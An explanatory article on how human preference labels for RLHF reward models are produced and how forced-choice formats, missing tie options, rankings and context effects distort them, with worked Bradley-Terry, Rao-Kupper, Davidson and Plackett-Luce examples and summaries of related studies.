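# How rating formats, deadlines and pay distort human preference labels for reward models

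## How human judgements become a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) tunes a language model towards answers that people prefer. Developers use it where nobody can write a formula for a good answer, for instance when the task is to give a clear explanation or write a short poem. A developer or contractor pays annotators (some sources call them labellers or raters) to compare answers produced by a model. Annotators record their judgements as preference labels, each of which says that one answer is better than another or equal to it. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these labels, and the developer then adjusts the language model until the reward model gives its answers high scores.

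The method became widely known through ChatGPT in late 2022. The RLHF Book, a textbook by Nathan Lambert published in print in 2026, divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimise the language model against the reward model's scores.

The middle step depends on annotators, who often have to choose a better response even when they see no difference in quality, use a scale somebody else designed, meet a deadline and pass a quality check. Each constraint can alter the label, and the reward model learns only from the labels.

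### One label, from screen to model

In *Lecture 2* of the course that accompanies the book, Lambert gives an example in which an annotator compares two answers to the prompt "Explain why the sky is blue in one sentence." One answer attributes the colour to Rayleigh scattering, in which air molecules scatter short blue wavelengths more than long ones. The other mentions light and "the atmosphere and stuff" and concludes that it's basically just physics. The annotator clicks on the first.

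For training, the developer keeps the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. Some interfaces also collect notes or an overall grade for the conversation, but the standard training pair leaves these out. It also omits how long the annotator hesitated and whether both answers looked poor. The RLHF Book points out that the chosen answer need not be correct, only better than the rejected one.

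The developer then takes a language model, usually the instruction-following one from the first step, and adds a small layer that outputs a single score after the model has read the prompt and one answer. Training on the pairs raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. Developers usually make only one pass through the data, because further passes tend to cause overfitting.

In the last step, the language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more probable. Lambert writes the objective as the average score minus a penalty that grows as the tuned model drifts from its starting point. The penalty is there because the score is only a proxy for what people want. A developer can also use the reward model without further training, by generating n answers and keeping the one with the highest score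 (best-of-n selection). Other methods, the best known of which is Direct Preference Optimization, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same human-labelled pairs.

By the end of this process, the click about the sky slightly influences answers to prompts that the annotator never saw. Reward models are meant to generalise in this way, but this also means that a habit shared by many annotators can affect answers to a wide range of prompts.

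### The Bradley-Terry model

The usual bridge from clicks to scores is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength, and the chance that a judge prefers A to B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. Neural networks produce scores that can be negative, so developers write each strength as e raised to the power of a score. With d for the score of A minus the score of B, the formula becomes:

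P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If the reward model gives the Rayleigh answer a score of 3 and the vague answer a score of 2, then d is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and the probability is 1/1.37, or 73%. A difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 3 gives 95%. So in a reward model, preference strength (how much better one answer is) is the difference between two scores.

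Training uses the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the label the annotator actually recorded:

loss = −ln P(chosen preferred to rejected) = ln(1 + e^(−d))

where d is now the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. If the annotator picks the Rayleigh answer, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator picks the vague one, d is −1 and the loss is 1.31.

The slope of this loss determines how strongly each label pushes the score difference towards the chosen answer. The strength of the push equals the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. At a difference of 1, a label for the Rayleigh answer pushes the difference up with a strength of 0.27, and a label for the vague answer pushes it down with a strength of 0.73. If 73 of 100 annotators choose the Rayleigh answer, the upward and downward pushes each total about 19.7, so the score difference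 stays at 1. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the general result that minimising this loss moves the model's predicted probabilities towards the win rates in the labels, whether or not those win rates are right.

The formula uses only the difference d between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves d at 1, so neither the probability nor the loss changes. Both answers in a pair normally respond to the same prompt, so a developer could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt and fit the data equally well. A score of 4 for an answer about the sky and a score of 2 for a poem therefore don't show that the first is better work. Two excellent answers and two dreadful ones can also produce the same loss if the gap within each pair is the same. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a reward model as a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute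 measuring device.

Annotators conventionally compare answers to the same prompt, but Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, saw no inherent advantage in this restriction and argued for comparisons across prompts. They also spelled out what the formula assumes about annotators. Every answer has a fixed true score. Each annotator perceives that score plus a personal error, and picks the answer that seems to score higher. The difference between the two errors follows a bell-shaped (logistic) distribution centred on zero, independently for each comparison. Under these assumptions, the 73% comes entirely from annotators' errors, and the errors favour neither answer. Much of the evidence on formats, deadlines and pay bears on whether the errors do favour one answer.

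### The formats that annotators meet

In the simplest case, an annotator clicks on whichever of two answers they prefer. Developers also ask annotators several other questions, and each produces a different kind of record.

| Format | Sample question | What the record holds |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | "How good is this answer, from 1 (very poor) to 5 (excellent)?" | One absolute score for one answer |
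| Pairwise comparison | "Which of these two answers is better?" | A winner, or a tie where the interface offers one |
| Comparison with a strength scale | "Is A much better, better, about the same, worse or much worse than B?" | A direction and a rough size |
| Full ranking | "Put these four answers in order, best first." | An order, which implies six pairs |
| Best-and-worst choice | "Which of these four answers is the best, and which is the worst?" | Five of the six pairs; the middle two stay unordered |
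| Rubric | "Does the answer name the cause of the blue colour? Does it keep to one sentence?" | A mark for each criterion, which a formula combines into one score |

A pairwise comparison is a forced choice when the annotator may not answer "equal" or "cannot judge". A strength scale with an even number of points also forces a choice, because it has no neutral middle point. Lambert's *Lecture 8* treats both the number of points and the tie option as design choices that change the data. A ranking without ties forces a choice on every pair of answers, which means six choices for four answers and 36 for nine. These pairs are not independent evidence, since they share a prompt and come from one person in one sitting, so developers reduce the weight of each pair when they train on rankings.

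*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also lists demonstrations and written critiques as forms of feedback. Many products give users little more than a thumbs-up button.

Most of this variety disappears before training. According to the RLHF Book, developers commonly reduce strength scales and ratings to "chosen" and "rejected", so "slightly better" and "far better" become the same label. To convert ratings, the developer first pairs a high-rated answer with a lower-rated one to the same prompt. Developers can preserve the strength of a preference by subtracting a margin from the score difference inside the loss. If the chosen answer is rated 5 and the rejected one 2, the margin is 3, and the model must score the chosen answer 3 points higher to reach the loss it would otherwise have with equal scores. Meta used such a margin for Llama 2 but dropped it for Llama 3 after seeing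 diminishing gains at larger scale. How much strength labels matter therefore depends on how the developer uses them.

### Where human labels remain in 2026

Developers now use three cheaper signals alongside human preference labels. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check an answer against a known solution or a test, and developers reward the model when its answer passes. For open-ended tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a shift to rubrics whose criteria a language model marks, an approach that depends heavily on the quality of the marking model. The third signal is AI feedback, in which a language model compares responses in place of a person.

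The RLHF Book reports that the balance of human and synthetic preference labels in the latest models is unknown. It says academic work finds synthetic labels about as good as human ones, but leading laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Published research also continues to use human labels. For example, *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) has people compare plans for repairing damage after an AI agent has done something harmful on a computer, then trains a reward model on those comparisons as an alternative to prompting a language model with a rubric. People also still provide the ground truth for many evaluations, including some that test the automatic judges.

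Manning, the textbook's publisher, calls human data high-noise and low-bias. That would make the weakness of human labels easy to fix, but whether the description is accurate depends on the conditions under which people produce the labels.

### Random error and systematic bias

Random errors, such as misreading a sentence or clicking the wrong button, can shift labels in either direction. Systematic bias shifts them consistently in one direction, as when tired annotators rate long answers higher because they look thorough at a glance.

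Under the Bradley-Terry formula, if the true scores of two answers differ by 1, careful annotators choose the better one 73% of the time. With 100 labels, the observed share typically lands within four or five percentage points of 73. With 10,000 labels, it typically lands within half a point. Now suppose that the worse answer is longer, and that haste leads annotators to overrate it by 1.5. They then perceive a difference of −0.5, and only 38% of them choose the better answer. With 10,000 labels, the observed share is just as close to this figure. A reward model fitted to those labels ranks the worse answer higher, with more confidence than if it had been fitted to 100 labels.

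Even when errors are random, more labels recover the order of the answers but not the full size of the difference between them. If one click in ten lands on the wrong button regardless of the answers, the better answer's share of clicks falls from 73% to about 68%, and the fitted difference settles near 0.78 instead of 1.

Pairs of answers that are close in quality need the most labels. When the true difference is 0.1, annotators favour the better answer only 52.5% of the time, and it takes about 1,600 labels to put that share two standard errors away from 50%. A difference of 1 takes fewer than 20. In practice, most pairs get far fewer labels than either number. Sun and colleagues note that a given answer typically enters one comparison, whereas on a public leaderboard of 130 chatbots the average chatbot had taken part in more than 26,000. A reward model compensates by pooling labels across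 similar pairs. Pooling averages out stray clicks but not a bias towards longer answers, because length is a feature that thousands of otherwise unrelated pairs have in common.

Evaluators can disagree without anyone being mistaken, since some people want a brief answer and others want detail. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling many evaluators yields a single score that depends on whom the developer sampled and how the developer combined their labels, rather than a neutral "human preference". Because disagreement can reflect preference as well as error, error rates are difficult to measure from outside. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) compared human feedback data with the verdicts of a committee of reward models and found low or no agreement for over 25% of the data. They traced the unreliability to six sources, including mislabelling and subjective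 preference. The committee can also be wrong, so the 25% figure is not an error rate for the human labels.

### Where the pressure comes from

Pay, checks on the work, working conditions and the rating format all affect how an annotator gets from reading the answers to recording a label.

Pay and quality checks determine which behaviour benefits the annotator. Buyers can't directly observe how much care an annotator takes, so they rely on indirect measures. These include gold questions, which are test items with known answers hidden among the ordinary ones, self-consistency checks, which show an annotator the same item twice and compare the two labels, and agreement with other annotators. An annotator who learns what a check rewards may start giving the label most likely to pass it instead of the one they prefer.

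Working conditions include the deadline, the length of the texts, the instructions and the freedom to skip an item. Deadlines start with the developer's contract for preference data. The RLHF Book describes a typical contract as lasting about six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Developers want the comparisons to include answers from their current model, so late labels lose much of their value and everyone involved has a reason to hurry.

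The answer format affects even patient, well-paid annotators because it limits what they can record. It is also easier to study theoretically than deadlines or pay. For two equally good answers, the Bradley-Terry formula predicts an even split, so forcing a choice does not distort the order of the scores if annotators break ties evenly. If they break ties by length, or by which answer is on the left, the training data will contain a preference that none of them had.

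## What statistical theory says about forced choices

The Bradley-Terry formula does not allow for ties. Two extensions, from 1967 and 1970, add a tie as a third outcome. Researchers can use them to work out what annotators would have recorded if the interface had offered a tie, and how omitting that option affects the fitted scores.

### Two formulas with room for a tie

Rao and Kupper (1967) kept the picture of an annotator who perceives the true difference between two answers plus a random error. They added a threshold. As Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, recount, Rao and Kupper reasoned that some judges can't express a real preference because their "sense of perception is not sharp enough" to detect a small difference. Such a judge declares a winner only if the perceived difference exceeds a threshold α, and otherwise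 calls a tie. Write θ for e^α and, as before, d for the score of A minus the score of B. Then:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + θe^(−d))

P(B preferred to A) = 1 / (1 + θe^(d))

P(tie) = (θ² − 1) / [(1 + θe^(−d)) (1 + θe^(d))]

When θ is 1, the threshold is zero, ties never occur and the first line reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula. A larger θ makes ties more likely. Two equally good answers tie with probability (θ − 1)/(θ + 1), which is 1/3 for θ = 2, 1/2 for θ = 3 and 2/3 for θ = 5.

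Davidson (1970) started from a rule known as Luce's choice axiom. Among comparisons that do produce a winner, it requires the odds of A against B to equal the ratio of their strengths, e^d. Rao and Kupper's formula breaks this rule. Davidson also wanted the probability of a tie to be proportional to the geometric mean of the two winning probabilities (the square root of their product). With ν controlling how common ties are, this gives:

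P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d) + 2νe^(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2νe^(−d/2) × P(A preferred to B)

Under both formulas, ties are most likely between equally good answers and rare between very unequal ones. Suppose a developer discards the ties and fits Bradley-Terry to the remaining labels. If annotators behave as Davidson assumed, those labels have the right odds and the fit recovers the true difference between answers, but if they behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, the fit exaggerates the difference, because the only comparisons left are those in which the annotator perceived a large gap.

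### Where the missing ties go

Suppose θ is 2 and one answer is truly better by 1. Under the Rao-Kupper formulas, annotators with a tie button pick the better answer 57.6% of the time, pick the worse one 15.5% of the time and call a tie 26.9% of the time. Without the button, they have to pick an answer in those 26.9% of comparisons too. The table shows the difference a Bradley-Terry model would estimate from the labels in each case. It also includes two ways a developer might handle ties when the interface allows them.

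| What becomes of the ties | Share for the better answer | Fitted difference |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators follow the faint difference they perceived | 73.1% | 1.00 |
| Annotators pick at random | 71.0% | 0.90 |
| Annotators pick the longer answer 80% of the time, and it is the worse one | 63.0% | 0.53 |
| Annotators pick the longer answer 80% of the time, and it is the better one | 79.1% | 1.33 |
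| The developer counts each tie as half a vote for either answer | 71.0% | 0.90 |
| The developer discards the ties | 78.8% | 1.31 |

Random tie-breaking reduces the measured difference in quality by about a tenth. Favouring longer answers distorts the measurement more, since the same difference in quality comes out as 0.53 or 1.33 depending on which answer is longer.

The habit also produces a fitted difference between equal answers. When θ is 2, two equal answers each win a third of the time and tie the remaining third. If 80% of those ties go to the longer answer, it gets 60% of the labels, and the fitted difference is ln(60/40), or about 0.41 in its favour.

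Forced labels alone don't show why annotators chose one answer more often. A 60–40 split can come from two equal answers and a habit of choosing by length, or from a real difference of 0.41 and annotators who follow their faint perceptions. With a tie button, equal answers would give 33% for each answer and 33% ties, while the real difference would give 43% for the better answer, 25% for the worse and 32% ties. The practical effect depends on how often annotators would have called a tie.

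### Shrinking preference strength

Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, turned the case of random tie-breaking into a theorem. They assume that annotators follow the Rao-Kupper model, that the interface offers no tie, and that annotators then pick either answer with equal probability. The share of labels for A is therefore P(A preferred to B) plus half of P(tie). Setting this equal to the Bradley-Terry probability and solving for the fitted difference gives:

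fitted difference = d + ln[(2θ + (1 + θ²)e^(−d)) / (1 + θ² + 2θe^(−d))]

The logarithm always has the opposite sign to d, so forcing a choice makes every preference look weaker than it is, even with unlimited data. The shrinkage never exceeds ln[(1 + θ²)/(2θ)], which is 0.22 for θ = 2 and 0.96 for θ = 5. Close pairs shrink the most in proportion to their size. For θ = 2, a very small difference shrinks by about 11% and a difference of 5 by about 4%. For θ = 5, small differences shrink by 44%.

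The fitted difference always rises with the true one, so the better answer in a pair still gets the higher score, but the size of the gap is distorted. This matters less to a developer who only wants the higher-scoring of two answers than to one who runs reinforcement learning, which weighs the score against a penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Liu, Ge and Zhu first checked the theorem with an invented reward function with known values. They trained one network on labels that included ties, using the Rao-Kupper formula, and an identical network on forced choices, with ties broken at random, using Bradley-Terry. The second network's errors in preference strength were larger by 0.02 for θ = 2 and by 0.035 for θ = 10. These differences are in the predicted direction but small.

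They also proposed a correction for existing datasets that lack ties. At each training step, the developer solves the formula backwards for the true difference and uses it to adjust the loss. They tested the correction with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which skips the separate reward model, on Anthropic's public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. With a very small language model, the correction raised accuracy on held-out preferences from 53.3% to 60.4% at θ = 5. With a larger one, answers from the corrected version beat answers from the ordinary version in 56% of comparisons that had a winner according to one AI judge, and 54% according to another.

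That gain is hard to attribute to better handling of ties. A θ of 5 implies that equally good answers tie two thirds of the time, but the researchers chose the value because it gave the best accuracy, without measuring how often annotators hesitate. When they used two large language models to find equally good pairs in the same dataset, one flagged 847 and the other 3,553 out of more than 160,000. The correction is also related to the margins that Meta used for Llama 2, and a margin can improve training for reasons unrelated to ties. The paper lists the lack of human-labelled ties as its main limitation.

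### Finer labels and the wisdom of the crowd

A simpler proposal does without a threshold. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, give every label a number z between 0 and 1. A label of 1 means that A is better, 0 means that B is better and 0.5 means a tie. A five-point scale can add 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.25 for "slightly worse". The loss becomes:

loss = −z ln P(A preferred to B) − (1 − z) ln P(B preferred to A)

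with both probabilities from the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. A tie thus counts as half a vote each way. Their complaint about current practice is waste. For Llama 3, Meta asked annotators for four grades of preference, then treated "significantly better" and "better" as the same label and threw the two weaker grades away.

The theory needs one assumption, which is that the average label for a pair equals the share of the population that prefers A, whatever the scale. If 80% of people prefer A, annotators with a tie button can satisfy this by recording 60% wins for A and 40% ties, because a tie counts as half a win and 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. The paper calls this the wisdom of the crowd, after Francis Galton's 1907 report of a competition to guess the weight of an ox. The 787 guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. To make labels fit the assumption more closely, Liu, Pan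 and colleagues suggest telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of people would prefer the answer.

Under this assumption all scales have the same expected loss, so with unlimited data they lead to the same reward model. With limited data, a finer scale has an advantage over a two-way choice. The proof uses Rademacher complexity, which measures how easily a class of models can fit pure noise and so bounds how much worse a model may do on new data than in training. This complexity is no higher for labels from any finer scale than for two-way labels, and no lower than for labels that state the exact population share.

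The table above illustrates why. The better answer averages 71.0% of the vote whether ties are counted as half-votes or broken at random. But breaking ties at random adds noise, and the variance of a single label falls from 0.206 to 0.139 when annotators can say "equal". A developer would therefore need about a third fewer labels for the same precision.

The experiments fit the theory, at least on pairs from outside the training dataset. Liu, Pan and colleagues took a dataset of 80,000 pairs, used a strong existing reward model to estimate how likely each answer was to win, and drew labels from those estimates on scales with two, three or five points. They trained two small reward models on each set of labels. On RewardBench, a public test of reward models, the first model scored 76.7% with two points, 80.2% with three and 81.0% with five. The second scored 82.4%, 85.8% and 85.8%. On held-out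 pairs from the training dataset, scores differed by less than half a percentage point between scales.

A second experiment held the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on similar pairs improved when a quarter or half of the training pairs were ties. In one model, it rose from 92.2% to 93.4% with a quarter ties. RewardBench results went up for some mixtures and down for others. Training only on ties made the reward model useless, as expected, since a model can fit every tied label by giving all answers the same score.

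Every label in these experiments came from a procedure that satisfies the assumption by construction, but nobody knows whether annotators satisfy it. In the worked example, annotators who follow faint perceptions give the better answer 73.1% of their votes under a forced choice, but an average of 71.0% when the developer counts ties as half-votes, so the scale changes the average slightly. Annotators who break ties by length violate the assumption far more seriously. The theorem therefore compares formats only by how much noise they add, and leaves out the bias that makes forced choices worrying.

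Liu, Pan and colleagues also argue against using Rao and Kupper's formula for reward models. It adds a threshold that someone has to tune, and a five-point version would need three such parameters. They point out that predicting draws is useful in football, whereas a reward model only has to capture which answers people prefer. These are fair practical objections, but if annotators behave as Rao and Kupper assumed, half-votes leave the estimated difference at 0.90, and only a model of the ties recovers the true value of 1.

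### Training on ties

During training, a tie counted as half a vote for each answer pulls the two answers' scores together. When the fitted scores differ by 1, this pull has a strength of 0.23, on the same scale as the pushes from ordinary labels. A tie under the Rao-Kupper formula with θ = 2 pulls harder, at 0.42. Both pulls disappear when the scores are equal. If two answers are equally good and their scores are already equal, a forced label pushes the scores apart with a strength of 0.5, in whichever direction the annotator happened to choose.

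*TODO* (Tie-rank Oriented Direct Preference Optimization; Guo, Yin and colleagues, 2024) built the Rao-Kupper threshold into Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO derives an implicit score for each answer from how much more probable the tuned model makes it than the starting model did. For a pair with a clear winner, TODO subtracts a margin, the threshold α, from the score difference. For a tied pair, it minimises the negative logarithm of the Rao-Kupper tie probability. The paper set α to 0.5 throughout, equivalent to a θ of 1.65, so answers with equal scores tie about a quarter of the time.

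The researchers tuned Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B, two open language models, on sets of 20,000 pairs of answers, of which between 0 and 30% were ties. A pair counted as a tie if GPT-4 had given both answers the same quality score. They also trained Mistral on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare chatbots and can judge two answers to be tied. The table gives the percentage of held-out preferences that each version of Mistral predicted correctly.

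| Method | GPT-4 scores, no ties | GPT-4 scores, 20% ties | Arena votes, no ties | Arena votes, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4 | 75.0 | 77.5 | 76.3 |
| TODO | 77.2 | 76.4 | 76.8 | 78.5 |

Ordinary DPO did worse with ties in both datasets. TODO gained 1.7 points from the human ties and lost 0.8 from those based on GPT-4's scores. On six general benchmarks, TODO's average was higher for both language models at every share of ties, but much of this advantage has little to do with ties. Mistral's largest gap, 71.0 for TODO against 66.2 for DPO, appeared when the training data contained no ties, so it must come from the margin that TODO adds to clear pairs. Llama's gaps were between 0.2 and 0.6 points.

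Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in translation and summarisation. For each source sentence, they used an automatic quality measure to pick the two translations closest in quality, and treated the pair as a tie. Adding these pairs to ordinary DPO training, with the marginally better translation labelled as the winner, lowered translation quality and kept the tuned model closer to its starting point. Versions of DPO based on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas could train on the same pairs, labelled as ties, without this drop in quality. This supports the developers who discard close pairs when their training method can't represent a tie.

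How ties are handled sometimes hardly matters. *RENEW* (2026) trains models that predict how puzzle environments such as mazes and Sokoban will respond to actions, using comparisons from a simulated judge. When two predictions were exactly equally accurate, *RENEW* either dropped the pair or labelled it 0.5. Across three environments, the results differed little, mostly within the margin of error, and neither method was consistently better. However, the simulated judge had no systematic biases, such as favouring the longer answer in a tied pair, so the experiment compares two sensible ways to treat ties and doesn't test what happens when an interface forbids them.

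These experiments show that a model can learn from ties when its loss function accounts for them. They provide much less evidence about how paid annotators behave without a tie button. None of them compared reward models trained on labels from the same people with and without that button.

### When more than one answer is defensible

In Rao and Kupper's account, a tie means that the annotator can't perceive a difference. But annotators can also see a difference clearly and still find either verdict reasonable. For example, one answer to a medical question may be short and clear and the other long and thorough, and the instructions may not specify which quality matters more.

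Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use the term rating indeterminacy for cases where more than one option could reasonably apply. They compare forced choice, where the rater selects one option, with what they call response-set elicitation, where the rater marks every option that could reasonably apply. The two methods give the same information only when no rater would mark more than one option.

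An early version of the paper *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* splits a forced-choice label into three parts: the set of options that a careful rater would endorse, the lapses of attention that alter this set, and the rule by which the rater picks one option from the resulting set. The last part produces what the paper calls forced-choice selection effects. In its notation, the recorded distribution of labels is O = F(Eθ*), where θ* is the distribution of carefully considered response sets (unrelated to the tie parameter θ), the matrix E contains the error rates, and F contains the probability of picking each option from each set.

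A made-up example shows how much F can affect the result. Suppose that 30% of annotators would accept only A as the better answer, 20% would accept only B, and 50% would accept either. If the last group picks A 80% of the time, A gets 70% of the labels, but if they pick A 20% of the time, A gets 40% and loses. The annotators' views of the answers are the same in both cases. The majority differs because the interface requires a single pick and the last group chooses differently.

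The theorem also gives a way to recover θ* from the recorded labels, but it requires the probability that someone who picked A would also have accepted B. Forced-choice labels don't contain that information, so a developer would have to collect response sets for at least some items. The derivation also assumes that all raters make errors at the same rates and resolve a given response set in the same way, which is probably untrue of any real workforce.

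A tie button only partly solves this problem. Guerdan and colleagues note that adding "maybe" to a yes-or-no question works if the instructions tell raters to choose it whenever both answers are reasonable. In a pairwise comparison, "equal" would need a similar instruction, because "I see no difference" and "it depends on what you want" are different judgements. Without one, some raters who think it depends will press "equal" and others will pick a winner.

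The paper's experiments test automatic judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs, so they are only indirect evidence about reward models. Researchers usually check such judges by measuring their agreement with human labels. In its final version, which covers 11 rating tasks and 9 commercial language models, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* reports that judges selected by forced-choice agreement performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. This happens because people and language models resolve the same ambiguity in different ways, so a judge can match the forced labels without matching what people find acceptable.

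*Beyond the Binary* (Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence closer to preference labelling. Three annotators estimated, for 150 pairs of answers, how many people out of ten would prefer each answer, and the study compared these estimates with the predictions of a widely downloaded reward model trained on two-way labels. The correlation was 0.80 for prompts with a single correct answer and 0.57 for prompts with several. Part of this gap arises because more of the prompts with several correct answers came from datasets that the reward model had never seen, but a gap remained within the familiar datasets (0.84 against 0.69). The correlation was almost the same for pairs that were paraphrases of each other (0.63) as for distinguishable pairs (0.64). If that holds beyond this small sample, near-duplicates are a smaller problem for reward models than pairs in which both answers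 are good in different ways. The study did not vary the label format, so the forced choice is only one possible cause of the gap between the two kinds of prompt.

### Why some statisticians still force a choice

In the Rao-Kupper example, any loss from forced choices depends on how annotators break ties. The first row of the table shows a case with no loss. In the Rao-Kupper model, an annotator who calls a tie still perceives a difference, but one below the threshold for stating a preference. If annotators who are forced to choose follow that faint impression, the labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly and the fitted difference is 1, which matches the true difference. With θ = 2, this only requires annotators to favour the better answer in about 58% of the cases they would have called ties.

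People who would call two answers equal may therefore still pick the better one more often than chance when forced to choose, and a tie button can lose that information. The theorem of Liu, Ge and Zhu excludes this possibility by assuming that these people would choose either answer with equal probability. The assumption is most plausible when the answers really are equivalent, and less plausible when annotators could have told them apart with another minute's reading.

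In *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017) recommend forced choice for a related reason. They study image quality, where observers compare, for example, two versions of a compressed photograph. They simulated 10,000 experiments in which neighbouring images differed in quality by one unit, the difference at which 75% of observers pick the better image. Simulated observers chose "no preference" when the difference fell below a personal threshold that averaged 0.7 units, and the analysis split each of these votes equally between the two images.

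The tie option gave narrower confidence intervals, consistent with the lower variance in the worked example. But the estimated differences were always too small, and this bias outweighed the gain in precision. Observers had said "no preference" when there was a difference, and counting those answers as half-votes treated the difference as zero. The same loss appears in the half-vote row of the table, where a true difference of 1 becomes 0.90. Half-votes and coin flips shrink a preference equally on average, so the simulation gives a reason not to count ties as half-votes, but it doesn't rule out modelling them.

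Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk make the same point. A formula like Davidson's could remove the bias, but their software didn't include one, and estimating its tie parameter would require extra data on how often observers choose "no preference" between two identical items. Developers who collect preference labels could gather similar data cheaply by occasionally showing annotators two copies of the same answer. If annotators have a tie button, these pairs would show how readily they use it. If they have to pick one, the pairs would show whether they tend to favour the left or right side. Testing whether they favour length would require pairs that differ in length and little else.

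## Forced rankings and fixed grade quotas: models and evidence from other fields

An annotator who ranks a set of answers makes many forced choices at once. A grade quota, or forced distribution, fixes how many answers get each grade, for example one "top", two "middle" and one "bottom" in every set of four. Both formats make annotators distinguish between answers they might otherwise have rated equal. Researchers have studied quotas mainly in staff appraisal, where General Electric made them famous in the 1980s. Much of the evidence on how people choose from larger sets comes from consumer research.

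### Thirty-six pairs from one judgement

Ranking several answers together takes less reading than judging them in pairs. Nine answers form 36 pairs, and an annotator who judged each pair separately would have to read every answer eight times. OpenAI had annotators rank up to nine answers at a time for InstructGPT, the predecessor of ChatGPT.

The drawback is that errors in the 36 labels come in clusters. If an annotator misreads the best answer and ranks it last, all eight pairs that include it have the wrong winner. These labels all push down that answer's score, and the remaining pairs can't correct the mistake because they don't include that answer. If the annotator had ranked it three places too low, three pairs would be wrong.

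Clustering makes a given error rate more harmful. Suppose that 5% of labels are wrong. If errors are independent across pairs, a set of 36 pairs contains 1.8 wrong labels on average and almost never as many as eight. Rankings produce the same average if 22.5% of them have one answer at the opposite end from where it belongs, which makes eight labels wrong, and the rest are perfect. But the number of wrong labels per prompt then has 6.5 times the variance, so averaging over the 36 pairs reduces the effect of errors only about as much as averaging over five or six independent pairs would. The loss is smaller if annotators mostly make smaller mistakes, such as swapping two neighbours.

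Rankings also hide inconsistency. An annotator who judges pairs separately may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, perhaps because accuracy seemed important in one pair and brevity in the next. A cycle like this is a sign to the developer that the answers are close or the instructions unclear. A ranking can't contain a cycle, so the pairs taken from it always look consistent, however uncertain the annotator was.

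### The Plackett-Luce model

Developers can split a ranking into pairs and apply the Bradley-Terry formula to each. They can also fit the ranking as a whole with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats it as a series of choices. The annotator picks the best answer, sets it aside, picks the best of those that remain, and continues until one is left. At each step, the probability of picking an answer is e raised to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same quantity over all the remaining answers. For four answers with scores a, b, c and d:

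P(A first, then B, C, D) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c + e^d) × e^b / (e^b + e^c + e^d) × e^c / (e^c + e^d)

With scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the three factors are 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73. Their product is 0.31, so annotators would rank all four answers correctly 31% of the time. With only two answers, there is one factor, which is the Bradley-Terry formula.

The Plackett-Luce model counts a ranking of nine answers as eight choices instead of 36 pairwise labels, which reduces the double counting, but errors still cluster. If the annotator wrongly puts the best answer last, the model treats that answer as rejected in all eight choices.

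The model also makes an assumption about how people compare answers. The odds of picking A over B are e^(a−b), whatever other answers are available. Choice theorists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Seshadri, Peysakhovich and Ugander (2019), in *Discovering Context Effects from Raw Choice Data*, state it as an equality that must hold for any two sets S and T that both contain A and B:

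P(A chosen from S) / P(B chosen from S) = P(A chosen from T) / P(B chosen from T)

If this holds, a developer can show annotators sets of four or nine answers and learn the same scores as from pairs. Otherwise, the scores depend partly on which other answers the annotators saw with each one.

### How a third answer changes the comparison

People often violate the assumption. Tomlinson and Benson (2020), in *Learning Interpretable Feature Context Effects in Discrete Choice*, summarise three well-documented ways that the available options change people's preferences.

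In the decoy effect, an inferior option makes a similar but better one more attractive. Suppose annotators are evenly split between a thorough answer A and a brief answer B. The developer then adds C, which resembles A but contains a mistake. A now looks good by comparison, while B has no similar, worse answer to be compared with. If the decoy raises A's perceived score by 0.5, annotators prefer A to B 62% of the time, and a Plackett-Luce model fitted to their rankings scores A above B, even though annotators are evenly split when C is absent.

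The compromise effect makes people favour middle options. Some annotators shown a one-line answer, a paragraph and a full page will choose the paragraph because it avoids both extremes. If the answers are instead a paragraph, a page and three pages, the page becomes the compromise. The length these annotators prefer therefore depends on which lengths the language model produced.

The similarity effect hurts similar options because they split their supporters. Suppose half of annotators prefer brief answers and half prefer thorough ones, and they choose among one brief answer and two nearly identical thorough ones. If they pick only the best, the brief answer gets 50% of the votes and each thorough one gets 25%. Plackett-Luce would then score the brief answer 0.69 higher than either thorough one, even though it would tie with each in a pairwise comparison. This could matter for reward models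 because a language model often writes near-copies when it answers the same prompt several times.

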